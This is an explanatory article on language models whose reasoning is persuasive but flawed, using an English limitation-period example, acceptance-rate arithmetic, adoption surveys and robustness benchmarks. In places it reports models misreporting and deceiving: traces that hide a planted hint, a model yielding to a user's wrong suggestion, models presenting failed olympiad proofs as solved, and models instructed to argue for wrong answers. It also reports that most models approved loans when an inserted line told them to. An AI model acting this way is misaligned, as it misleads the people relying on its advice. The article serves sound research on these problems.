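# Persuasive but flawed reasoning by language models in education, law and decision support

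## What persuasive but flawed reasoning is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including reasons for its answers. Its reasoning is persuasive but flawed when the argument contains a false premise, an invalid step, an invented or misread source, or a decisive omission, and its intended readers accept the conclusion more often than they would if it were stated without the argument. The comparison matters because people also accept many wrong answers that come with no argument, and those are ordinary errors.

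Many people now take advice from language models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, with most messages being requests for information or practical guidance. Much of this use is harmless, but flawed advice is a concern in high-stakes advisory roles, where a person acts on it and an error can harm the person's health, liberty, finances, rights or learning.

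### Answer, reasoning trace and explanation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the preceding text. Developers first train it on very large bodies of text and then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards outputs that people, or a separate model of their preferences, rate highly. Many recent models also write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace looks like a person working through a problem on paper, and writing it improves results on hard questions.

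An explanation is the text a user receives as the grounds for an answer. It may be a summary of the trace, or the model may write it afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and withhold the full traces. In their experiment, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations justifying R1's answers. Such an explanation might be a good argument, but it does not record how R1 reached its answer.

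Training partly explains why a model can reach a correct answer through an invalid trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in prominent published recipes, the reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is right. A trace that helps the model reach a right answer is therefore rewarded whether or not its steps are valid. To test how weak the link between correct answers and valid traces can be, Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic school arithmetic, where a program can check every step, and gave some of the models traces that belonged to other problems. Those models still answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty correctly, although none of their traces was a valid derivation. Most of that success came from short problems (accuracy was 20% at fifteen steps, the top of the training range), and the models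 were tiny by current standards. The paper concludes that a right answer does not show that the trace before it is valid, but it does not conclude that traces are useless.

Studies of larger models provide similar evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems and found that the answer was often settled in a model's internal state before the trace appeared to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises tests in which models followed a hint planted in the question without mentioning it in the trace.

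A person taking a model's advice needs its argument to be right, which is a separate matter from whether the argument reflects the model's computation. A justification that the model composed after reaching its answer can be sound, and an accurate account of how it got there can contain a serious mistake.

### A valid argument with a false premise

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An argument can therefore fail by being invalid or by having a false premise. This valid argument has false premises and a false conclusion: "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time machine; so all toasters are time machines."

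Some flawed arguments are harder to spot, as in this example from English law. Suppose that a supplier broke a contract on 1 March 2019 and the client learned of it on 1 September 2020. The contract was an ordinary written one, not a deed, and there was no fraud or concealment. The client asks a language model whether a claim filed on 1 June 2026 would be in time. The model answers that it would, because the law allows six years from the day the client discovered the breach, so the period ends on 1 September 2026, three months after the filing date.

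The steps follow from one another and the arithmetic is correct, but the claim is about fifteen months late. Section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980 allows six years from the date on which the right to sue (the "cause of action") arose. The section covers "simple" contracts, which do not include deeds, as Stacey explains in *When does time start to run*. For breach of contract, the six years run from the date of the breach, as Lord Nicholls noted in a judgment quoted by Gough Square Chambers, a group of barristers. This applies whether or not the claimant could have known of the breach, according to *Out of Time* (2019) by Radcliffe Chambers, another group of barristers. The day of the breach does not count, so the period expired on 1 March 2025. That was a Saturday, and the limit extends to the next open day when the court office is closed, so the claimant might have had until the Monday.

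The false premise is believable because English law has real rules very close to it. For negligence claims over hidden damage, section 14A of the same Act allows six years from accrual or, if later, three years from the date of knowledge, as Litigation Letter's *Meaning of 'knowledge'* sets out. That extension would not have saved the client either, because three years from September 2020 ended in September 2023. Deliberate concealment also postpones the start of the limitation period. In Canada Square v Potter, a judgment published by The National Archives, time began to run only in November 2018, when Mrs Potter found out about a commission that the lender had kept from her. Contract and negligence claims can also expire at different times within one dispute. In an appeal Mr Justice Coulson heard in 2013, the contract claim was out of time, but the negligence claim on the same facts was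 arguably still in time. A reader who half remembers any of these rules may be easier to convince than one who knows no law.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention the lawyers who filed a brief with six non-existent citations from a language model. Searching for the case name exposes that kind of error in a minute. In the limitation example, looking up the source might do harm. The Act and section 5 both exist, and a client who reads the section will find the six years confirmed, followed by the word "accrued", which the section does not define. To see the mistake, the client needs the knowledge they lacked when they asked.

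Persuasiveness is a third property, alongside validity and the truth of the premises, and it depends on the reader as well as the argument. Philosophers have long called an argument that is persuasive but flawed a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the working definition "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Theorists disagree about whether a fallacy must seem better than it is. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst left this condition out of their definition as too subjective, while Douglas Walton kept it. Subjectivity is less of a problem for advice from language models, because researchers can count how many of the intended readers accept an argument and compare that with how many accept the conclusion when it is given without the argument.

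Trust also depends on whether readers notice the flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who flagged an error in a chain of reasoning reported much lower trust in the model's output, while those who missed the error trusted the output almost as much as readers of error-free reasoning did.

### The four cases

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed, which gives four combinations. The limitation example can illustrate three of them.

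| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "A claim filed on 1 June 2026 is late, because six years from the breach ended in March 2025." | "A claim filed on 1 February 2025 is in time, because six years run from discovery." |
| Wrong answer | Impossible for a deductive argument | "A claim filed on 1 June 2026 is in time, because six years run from discovery." |

The top right cell is easy to overlook. The client who files in February 2025 was not harmed, but now believes a false rule and may rely on it next time.

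Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions by three leading models to very hard physics questions, labelling the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions, the answer was right and the reasoning had no false steps. In 83, the answer was wrong and the reasoning contained an error. The remaining 24, roughly one in six of the right answers, had a false step in the reasoning. Grading by final answer alone would have passed all 24. That count is uncertain because the label covers any false claim, including one that made no difference to the result, and because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

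A model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning about supplied documents step by step, describes two ways this can happen. The model may ignore the document and rely on memorised information that happens to be correct, or it may make an error and then partly correct itself, leaving the error in its written reasoning. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended at the correct answer.

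The proportion of right answers with invalid traces also changes with problem difficulty. Puduppully and colleagues found that in models trained only on valid traces, right answers and valid traces almost always occurred together on familiar problems, but 31.6% of right answers on the hardest unfamiliar problems had an invalid trace. This is a failure of reasoning robustness, the degree to which a model's reasoning stays correct when wording, irrelevant details, difficulty or social pressure change.

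The remaining cell is good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. A sound deductive argument cannot do this, and Yeadon and colleagues found no examples of it. But a lot of advice is not deductive. A physician who weighs the test results properly and picks the most likely diagnosis will sometimes be wrong, even though the reasoning was good. So the outcome alone does not prove whether an argument was good or bad.

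### Accepting right and wrong advice

Whether a model's arguments help readers depends on what readers do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Good advice used | Good advice lost (underreliance) |
| Model is wrong | Error followed (overreliance, if the user should have rejected or checked it) | Error caught |

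Acceptance of right advice is the share of correct outputs that users judge correct or follow. Acceptance of wrong advice is the share of incorrect outputs that they judge correct or follow. Discrimination is the first share minus the second, and when it is zero, users cannot tell good advice from bad. Ibrahim and colleagues separate overreliance from trust because overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A person can distrust a system and still follow it to save time.

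A single acceptance rate is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users accept 80 of every 100 right answers and 60 of every 100 wrong ones, so discrimination is 20 points. If adding an explanation to each answer raises those figures to 90 and 70, users follow more good advice and more bad advice, but discrimination is still 20 points. Palod and colleagues call explanations with this effect "persuasive but not informative".

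They also report a measure called false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is reasonable to measure, but it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the user's judgement. For users who accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, false trust is 43% (60 of every 140 accepted answers) if the model is wrong half the time. If the model is wrong one time in twenty, false trust drops to about 4%, although the users are just as bad at spotting errors.

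### Advice that the reader cannot check

In education, law and decision support (the use of models to inform choices in medicine, business or government), the person advised often cannot check the argument. A student asks because they have not yet learned the material, and the client in the limitation example asks because they do not know when the time limit starts to run. To study readers in this position, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, on the grounds that such people know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify it.

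Professionals are better placed to catch errors, though sometimes only slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that skilled people also accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate what they read. In many of these settings, people discover errors late, if at all. A lawyer may learn of a mistake about a limitation period only when the other side raises it, and a student's misconception may never be noticed.

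The fields differ in which errors are harmful. A legal client mainly needs a correct answer, while a student mostly needs to learn the reasoning, so a correct answer with a false derivation can be a failure of teaching.

### Error and deception

People can also use language models to mislead on purpose. A user might ask for a convincing case for something they know to be false, or a developer might tune a model to steer customers towards its own products. Writing about human arguers, Walton called an argument used intentionally to deceive a fallacy, and an unintentional lapse merely a blunder.

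Readers have difficulty telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with a model and then revise their answers. Some models were instructed always to argue for the wrong answer. When participants got no feedback on their revised answers, these models persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models that were always right, and the study treats the two as equally persuasive. With feedback, the always-wrong models persuaded participants 21% of the time and the always-right models 67%. These experiments tested deception, so the percentages may not apply to accidental errors, since a model told to defend a wrong answer may argue more forcefully than one that is simply mistaken. But like the client, the participants had only the conversation to go on.

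Deception and persuasive but flawed reasoning call for different remedies. Rules and penalties can target the person behind a deception. In the limitation example, the developer and the client both wanted a correct answer, so there is no motive to uncover, and someone has to check the law to find the error.

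## Why better reasoning can bring wider use and more harm

When a model reasons better, its answers are safer to follow, so people may consult it more often and institutions may let it advise on decisions they used to keep for trained staff. If use grows faster than the error rate falls, people follow more wrong advice in total. Economists call a similar pattern in energy use the rebound effect. Drivers with more efficient engines may drive so much further that they burn more fuel.

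### The concern in researchers' own papers

Machine learning papers often include an impact statement, a short passage on the work's possible effects outside research. Several recent papers on reasoning use theirs to raise part of this concern.

In *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a model with an extra reward for reasoning that raises its confidence in the correct answer. They hope such models could tutor students in logic, or show a lawyer or physician which premises lead to a conclusion. They also warn that "more persuasive and logically consistent outputs" could serve misinformation or "overly authoritative automation", and they recommend bias and misinformation audits, with human oversight where the stakes are high. The same clear layout that helps a lawyer find a bad premise can also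 make the argument more convincing to a lawyer who does not check.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often fail to recover from a mistake in their first step, and proposes a way to discard weak openings early that takes little compute. Its impact statement describes models' efficiency and robustness as "two crucial goals for scaling their deployment". It adds that lower costs could spread models into settings with underdeveloped safety mechanisms, and that people who misread the work might gain a false sense of security and adopt models blindly in sensitive workflows.

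A good test result can also be used to argue for giving models a new role. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that emotional hardship stories barely changed models' decisions on loans, medical triage and academic appeals. They ask whether models could be "more robust institutional arbiters" than people, and conclude that models could bring procedural consistency to decisions where emotion predictably sways human judgement. They acknowledge in their impact statement that an institution could cite this robustness to justify giving models sensitive roles without adequate oversight. The result would be a poor justification, because seven of the eight models complied when the researchers inserted a line telling them to approve regardless.

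*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) presents a system that checks the reasoning of several AI agents for errors before settling on an answer. The paper warns that users may trust the system's final decision too much because its structured process can look more reliable than a simple vote.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring robustness findings are. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models mostly recover when someone tampers with their reasoning traces, and presents this as support for safe deployment in high-stakes environments. By contrast, *Semantic Deception* (2025) argues that the word "reasoning" is misleading and potentially dangerous when applied to language models, because coherent text can hide deep failures in law, healthcare or education.

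These passages show that people who work on reasoning take seriously the possibility that better reasoning will bring wider use and more harm. They are weak evidence that this will happen, because none of them is based on a measurement of how a paper's results changed people's use of a model or their trust in it. They also leave out the quantities needed to determine whether better reasoning does more harm than good.

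### Counting accepted errors

A simple model puts those quantities together:

accepted errors = advised decisions × share of advice that is wrong × acceptance of wrong advice

An advised decision is one a person makes after consulting the model. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Advised decisions | 100,000 | 400,000 |
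| Share of advice that is wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 50% | 70% |
| Accepted errors | 5,000 | 11,200 |

The model's error rate falls by more than half, but accepted errors more than double, only because more people use it. Each user's risk of following a wrong answer drops from 5% to 2.8%, so every user has a good reason to prefer the new system. If use had stayed at 100,000 decisions, accepted errors would have fallen to 2,800.

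The break-even point is the ratio of the two risks, 5% divided by 2.8%, or about 1.8. The number of accepted errors falls if use grows by less than that factor and rises if it grows by more. The threshold also depends on how often users accept wrong advice. Had that rate stayed at 50%, use could have grown by a factor of 2.5 before accepted errors passed their old level.

People may accept a larger share of wrong answers from a better model because it has usually been right, so they check it less. The experiments with professionals address that possibility. But the share can also rise without any user becoming more trusting. Suppose 6,000 of the original 10,000 wrong answers contain crude mistakes, and users accept 2,200 of them. The other 4,000 contain subtle mistakes, and users accept 2,800. Users then accept 50% of the wrong answers overall. If better reasoning removes all the crude mistakes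 and none of the subtle ones, users accept 70% of the wrong answers that remain, although they treat each kind of mistake as before.

If people monitoring a system find that users accept a larger share of its wrong advice after an upgrade, users may have become less careful, or the upgrade may have removed the mistakes that were easy to spot. To find out which, a tester would have to show users the same set of wrong answers before and after the upgrade.

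The same arithmetic can separate the effect of persuasive but flawed reasoning from that of ordinary error. After the improvement, the model gives 16,000 wrong answers. If people would accept 55% of them when the model states only its conclusion, and 70% when it gives its argument, they accept 11,200 wrong answers with the arguments. They would have accepted 8,800 of these anyway, and the arguments account for the other 2,400. A developer could remove those 2,400 by making flawed arguments easier to spot. Reducing the other 8,800 would take more accurate answers, more checking or less use. Persuasive but flawed reasoning accounts for the smaller share of accepted errors in this example, but with other acceptance rates it could account for most of them or none.

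The error rate may also change as use spreads. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) points out that models are dependable where people can check outputs before acting, as with code, standardised tests and structured data, but that their value is much less clear in strategic decisions under uncertainty. An error rate from the first kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to the second. *RAudit* (2026) reports that models become more susceptible to social pressure as reasoning demands increase, which could also raise the error rate. If the model were wrong on 8% of the 300,000 new decisions and 4% of the original 100,000, accepted errors would reach 19,600.

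Better reasoning could also help users catch more of a model's mistakes, because the model might state its premises more plainly or say when it is unsure. With 400,000 decisions and a 4% error rate, users would have to accept only about 31% of the wrong advice to bring accepted errors back to 5,000. The formula allows for this, so the argument that better reasoning brings more harm depends on how users respond to the better model's remaining mistakes.

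### Errors people would have made anyway

The strongest objection is that this count ignores the errors people make without a model. Before the model improved, people made those 300,000 additional decisions without it, perhaps alone or with advice from a friend. If they got 8% of them wrong, they made 24,000 errors. With the improved model, they accept 8,400 wrong answers on the same decisions.

On this count, total errors across all 400,000 decisions fall from 29,000 (5,000 accepted model errors and 24,000 unaided ones) to 11,200, even though errors caused by AI more than double. Someone who looks only at incidents involving AI could therefore wrongly conclude that the technology was increasing errors overall.

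The objection is most convincing when people have no good alternative to the model. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other source of advice, so even a model that sometimes misleads them could be a large improvement. The objection is weaker when the model replaces skilled judgement. If the new users were specialists who made errors in 2% of decisions without the model, they would have made 6,000 errors on the 300,000 decisions, fewer than the 8,400 wrong answers they accept with it. In this example, the model reduces errors only for users whose unaided error rate is above 2.8%, so the same answers could reduce errors among the public and increase them among experts.

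#### Good advice that people reject

The comparison between 24,000 and 8,400 also makes the model look better than it is, because it assumes that nobody makes a mistake by rejecting good advice. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who rejects the right answer makes the wrong choice, so those rejections should be counted as errors.

Of the 300,000 new pieces of advice, 288,000 are right and 12,000 are wrong. If people's own mistakes are independent of the model's, then without advice they would have made 23,040 errors in the cases where the model is right and 960 in the cases where it is wrong. With advice, they make 8,400 errors in the cases where it is wrong, an increase of 7,440. To reduce errors overall, the model's right advice must therefore prevent more than 7,440 of the 23,040 errors, or nearly a third. This means users must follow right advice more than about 94.6% of the time, when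 they would have chosen the same answer 92% of the time without it.

People sometimes turn down good advice. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which ChatGPT alone produced better diagnostic reasoning than doctors, including those using ChatGPT. The paper interprets this as a sign that doctors may resist the model's reasoning even when it is correct. If so, part of the benefit described in the reply to the accepted-errors argument may not occur.

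The calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes and the user's are unrelated, which may not hold. Hard questions are hard for everyone, so a model may often be wrong where the user would have been wrong too, and its bad advice then adds fewer errors than the calculation suggests. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* describes a more worrying way for the mistakes to coincide, which it calls "fragile teaming". A decision-maker starts with a mistaken first impression, the model tends to agree with it, and the answer's fluent detail makes it more convincing. Strictly, the model has not caused a new error, because the person would have been wrong anyway. But it has failed when advice was most needed, and may have discouraged the person from asking someone else.

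#### Errors that cost different amounts

Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. In the example, unaided errors outnumber accepted model errors by 24,000 to 8,400. If each model error did nearly three times as much damage as an unaided one, the two groups would do about the same total damage.

The limitation example shows how an error backed by an argument could do more harm. Suppose the client had asked in early 2024, with more than a year left to sue. With no advice, the client might have felt unsure and rung a solicitor in time. A plausible argument that the period runs until September 2026 removes that doubt, so the client has no reason to hurry and may let the real deadline pass.

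Better reasoning may also make errors less severe. Untrained people can make wild mistakes, while a capable model may be only slightly wrong, for example by recommending the second-best treatment. Estimates of severity need evidence about a particular role, because a single average for "AI errors" would hide most of the differences between roles.

### One error across many users

A widely used model can give the same false premise to everyone who asks the same question. Without the model, people make different mistakes, and some get the answer right. One client may misremember the limitation period as three years, another may count from the wrong event, and a third may ask a colleague who knows the rule.

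This need not change the expected number of errors, but it makes the actual number vary more. Suppose the 300,000 new decisions consist of 300 questions, each asked by 1,000 people, and the model gives all 1,000 the same answer. At a 4% error rate, it gets about 12 questions wrong. Each of those produces 700 accepted errors, so the expected total is again 8,400. If every answer were right or wrong independently of the others, the standard deviation of that total would be about 90, and a result far from 8,400 would be very unlikely. With shared answers, the standard deviation is about 2,400, so the total could easily exceed 11,000 in a bad year, and an institution that had planned for the average would be unprepared.

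Shared errors also make a second opinion a weaker safeguard. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute ask the same model about a limitation period, neither may notice its mistake. Asking a different company's model helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make some of the same ones.

The problem can appear inside a single system. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* observes that a majority of agents can agree on a misleading answer. Its auditing method handles such majorities better, but the paper acknowledges that it may still fail when the agents' reasoning is very similar, when they share a subtle error, or when none of them has proposed the correct answer. In those cases, adding more agents of the same kind would increase agreement without adding much information.

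A model's repeated mistake can be easier to correct than 1,000 people's separate misunderstandings, because once someone finds it, the developer may be able to fix it for every future user. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone finds the error, and a persuasive argument tends to delay that. In the limitation example, a developer might hear nothing for years, until clients began to lose cases.

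### Does better reasoning cause wider use?

The argument assumes that use grows because reasoning improves. If people would have turned to the model anyway, the improvement can only help. Over 400,000 decisions, people would accept 20,000 errors from the old model and 11,200 from the better one.

When the improvement caused only part of the growth in use, its effect on accepted errors depends on how large that part was. The old model would produce 11,200 accepted errors at 224,000 decisions. So if more than 124,000 of the 300,000 new decisions would have come anyway, the improvement reduces accepted errors. It increases them only if it caused more than about 59% of the growth. Evidence that use has risen alongside reasoning ability is therefore not enough to show that the improvement increased accepted errors. That also requires evidence of what caused the rise, and adoption surveys provide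 much less of it.

#### Physicians

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of American physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. Participation was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

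The 81% figure may overstate use, because Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes it at one point as physicians reporting "awareness or use" of AI, which could include those who know of AI but don't use it. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives different numbers for the 2026 survey, with 2,051 physicians and 72% using AI. On either account, a clear majority of physicians now use AI for something.

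What physicians use AI for matters more to the accepted-errors argument. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that the average physician had 2.3 uses for AI in 2026, compared with 1.1 in 2023. This increase exceeds the 1.8-fold growth at which the illustrative example breaks even, but many of these uses are not advised decisions. Documenting clinical care is among the most common, and a flawed note is a different problem from a flawed recommendation. Summaries of medical research and standards of care are closer to advice, since a summary that omits an important exception could mislead a physician about treatment. The share of physicians using AI for such summaries rose by 26 percentage points from the previous survey, to 39%.

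Accounts of the same survey suggest several causes for physicians' growing use of AI. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), published by the association's own news service, says that physicians became more comfortable with AI as the tools became more sophisticated. This fits the idea that better models bring wider use, but two trends over the same years do not show that one caused the other. The ASCO Post emphasises that physicians increasingly use AI for documentation and summaries to help manage burnout. A physician who wants to finish the day's notes sooner might adopt a transcription tool without caring how well the underlying model reasons. TechTarget reports that physicians named data privacy and validation of safety as key drivers of adoption.

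#### Students

British students took up AI even faster. The share using it for assessments rose from 53% to 88% in a year, according to a survey of 1,041 students for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank (Freeman, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 2025). A year later, 94% used it to help with assessed work (HEPI, *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, 2026). Use for any purpose rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in December 2025 (The Decoder, *95% of UK students now use AI*).

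Reasoning models are unlikely to explain the largest jump, because DeepSeek R1, which brought long reasoning traces to a mass audience for free, came out in January 2025, just a month before Freeman's report. Earlier improvements in chatbots may have contributed, but so may their being free and available at any hour. The most common uses Freeman lists are explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas, all of which a student could get from a library or a tutor with more effort.

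Most of the growth in students' use of AI seems to have come from students acting on their own, without waiting for an institution to judge the tools reliable. In the 2026 survey, only 36% of students felt encouraged by their institution to use AI, and 38% said that it provided them with AI tools.

Because 94% of students already use AI for assessed work, the share who use it can hardly grow. Any future rise in decisions made with AI advice would have to come from students asking more questions or relying on the answers for more important things. A survey that measures only whether students use AI would miss both changes.

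#### Price

Research on reasoning can also make answers cheaper, so price is difficult to separate from reasoning. A common way to get a reliable answer is to have a model attempt a question many times and take the majority answer. Liao and colleagues started 64 attempts, continued only the 16 with the most promising openings, and matched the accuracy of 64 full attempts with less than 30% of the computation. A service that used this method instead of 64 full attempts would produce more than three times as many answers with the same computation.

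That saving improves efficiency but leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. In the accepted-errors model, each additional decision then adds errors at the old rate. A developer who passes on the saving as a lower price could therefore increase accepted errors without changing how well the model reasons. Whether that would be bad overall depends again on how well people would have decided without the model.

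#### Formal advisory roles

Institutions have moved more cautiously where a model's output carries legal or medical authority. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the result. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system handles prescription renewals. That same month, OpenAI introduced a health service for consumers within ChatGPT.

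Better reasoning probably mattered most for the arbitrator, because a system has to follow competing arguments through a file of documents before it can draft a usable decision. But lower cost and a faster result are also attractive in a small dispute. Renewing a prescription requires less reasoning than making a diagnosis, and Utah's pilot needed the state's permission to start, however capable the model was. A consumer health assistant faces fewer such barriers, and someone worried at two in the morning may use it simply because it is available.

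A human arbitrator who reviews an AI system's draft can reject it, so the quality of the argument affects whether the arbitrator accepts an error. If an AI system renews a prescription and no clinician reviews it, wrong decisions are effectively accepted 100% of the time, and the harm comes from ordinary error rather than persuasion. Persuasive but flawed reasoning is therefore mainly a danger in roles that keep a human reviewer, which institutions often regard as safer.

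#### Reasons for slow adoption

If institutions are holding back because language models haven't been shown to be reliable, better reasoning could lead them to use the models much more. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* argues that high-stakes deployments in business are likely to stall without demonstrable reliability. This supports the argument that better reasoning leads to wider use, but it is a forecast, and the paper offers an architecture meant to supply the missing reliability.

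Some of the resistance has little to do with how well a model reasons. The physicians in TechTarget's account worried about patient privacy and about losing their own skills. A more accurate model would not settle either concern, and it might make the second worse by giving physicians fewer chances to practise those skills. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of the physicians in the AMA survey strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician involved. Their opposition may slow what hospitals offer, but it can do little to stop patients from pasting scan reports into a chatbot at home.

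## Benchmark tests of reasoning that looks sound

The accepted-errors formula requires the share of advice that is wrong. That share usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers score a model without a human user. The simplest benchmarks only compare final answers with a key, so they mark correct answers as right even when the reasoning is bad. More demanding benchmarks disturb the reasoning to see whether it holds, grade it step by step, compare the stated reasoning with what actually changed the answer, or look up the sources it cites.

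### Irrelevant details and social pressure

A lender's decision should not depend on how sad the applicant's story is. Chun and Elkins tested whether models follow this principle, using scenarios such as a mortgage refinance in which the applicant's credit score is 672 and the rule requires 680. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and danger. Another adds a passage of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden. The model should refuse the application in both. A third version raises the score to 700, so the model should approve it. This version helps identify models that refuse every application.

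Across eight models, the stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Studies of people in similar situations find much larger effects. However, the third version, which changed the evidence, shows a weakness in the result. In two scenarios about academic appeals, models responded correctly to the change only 44% and 55% of the time, and a model that misses relevant evidence that often may be ignoring the sad story for the wrong reason. The finding is better supported in four of the financial and medical scenarios, where models responded correctly at least 97% of the time.

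Pressure had more effect in *RAudit*, where it took the form of a confident wrong answer. The model first solves a problem unaided, then gets it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The fall in accuracy measures the hint's effect. A second model, the "blind" auditor, then reads the reasoning without access to the correct answer, so it can judge only whether the steps support the conclusion. It scores the logic, the evidence, the attention to alternatives, and whether the argument treats a correlation as a cause. The first model then reads the auditor's criticism and answers again.

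Wrong hints lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points in tests of 500 school arithmetic problems per model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2% and recovered to 96.6% after the audit. In one of its traces, the model added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 to match the user's suggestion, a mismatch that an auditor can catch without an answer key.

The researchers also tried 1,000 short cases about cause and effect, each containing a trap such as a hidden common cause. Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 30.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% in mathematics. This gap is the basis for *RAudit*'s claim that harder reasoning makes models more susceptible to pressure. But the two tests differed in more than difficulty. The arithmetic test gave the hint with the problem, while the causal test applied pressure after the model had answered, and the subject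 matter differed too. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by late 2026. It is safer to conclude only that resistance to pressure on arithmetic is a poor guide to resistance elsewhere.

The measured effect of pressure on a model depends on which judge scores the answers. When a stronger model judged the same responses, the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was found to abandon right answers rose from 17.1% to 33.3%.

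The blind audit also has limits. In 51 causal cases, no form of criticism got any model to the right answer. The reasoning in these cases was well organised and named its variables, but it led coherently to a biased conclusion. An auditor that checks only whether the steps support the conclusion will find little wrong with such reasoning.

The loan and hint experiments are compatible because their tasks differ. In the loan scenarios, an explicit rule and one number determine the answer, and the story never mentions a different number. The causal cases have no such rule, so the model has to judge which explanation fits. Much professional advice is more like the causal cases, although applying a limitation period or a dosage threshold might be more like the loan scenarios.

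#### Disturbing the trace itself

False statements can also enter a model's reasoning trace, for example when a search tool returns one and the model adds it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* simulated this with nine open models. The researchers cut each trace off at one of five points, altered it, and let the model continue eight times. They added either noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, or errors, such as false steps or invented mathematical facts. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, and most models nearly always passed. After the researchers inserted an invented rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

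Rewording the reasoning trace lowered accuracy most consistently, although it looked like the most harmless alteration. Another model rewrote the trace so far, keeping its content but making it read more smoothly. Expressions of doubt, which make up about 15% of sentences in an ordinary trace, fell to about 7% in the reworded part and stayed low in the continuation. The reasoning also became about 60% shorter in three of the models, but longer in two others. The experiment did not test readers, but if they find assured prose more convincing, they could be persuaded by a style in which models make more mistakes.

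Two design choices limit the headline finding that models recover from errors. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, which excludes the hard cases in which a model's own mistakes are most likely. They also scored only the final answers, so a trace that kept a false step and still ended at the right number counted as a recovery.

### Checking every step of a proof

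Mathematical proofs are useful for studying arguments that only seem complete, because experts can usually agree on where a proof fails. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students in which every answer is a written proof. Each model tried each problem four times. Two expert judges marked every solution out of seven, looking for the first step that was wrong or unjustified.

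The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. The most common faults were logical, such as generalizing from one proven case to all cases, and some models dismissed essential steps as trivial.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas weak students who fail olympiad problems usually know they have failed. Only OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous proof, and it did so in just two attempts. OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini wrote some of the clearest solutions but averaged 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively.

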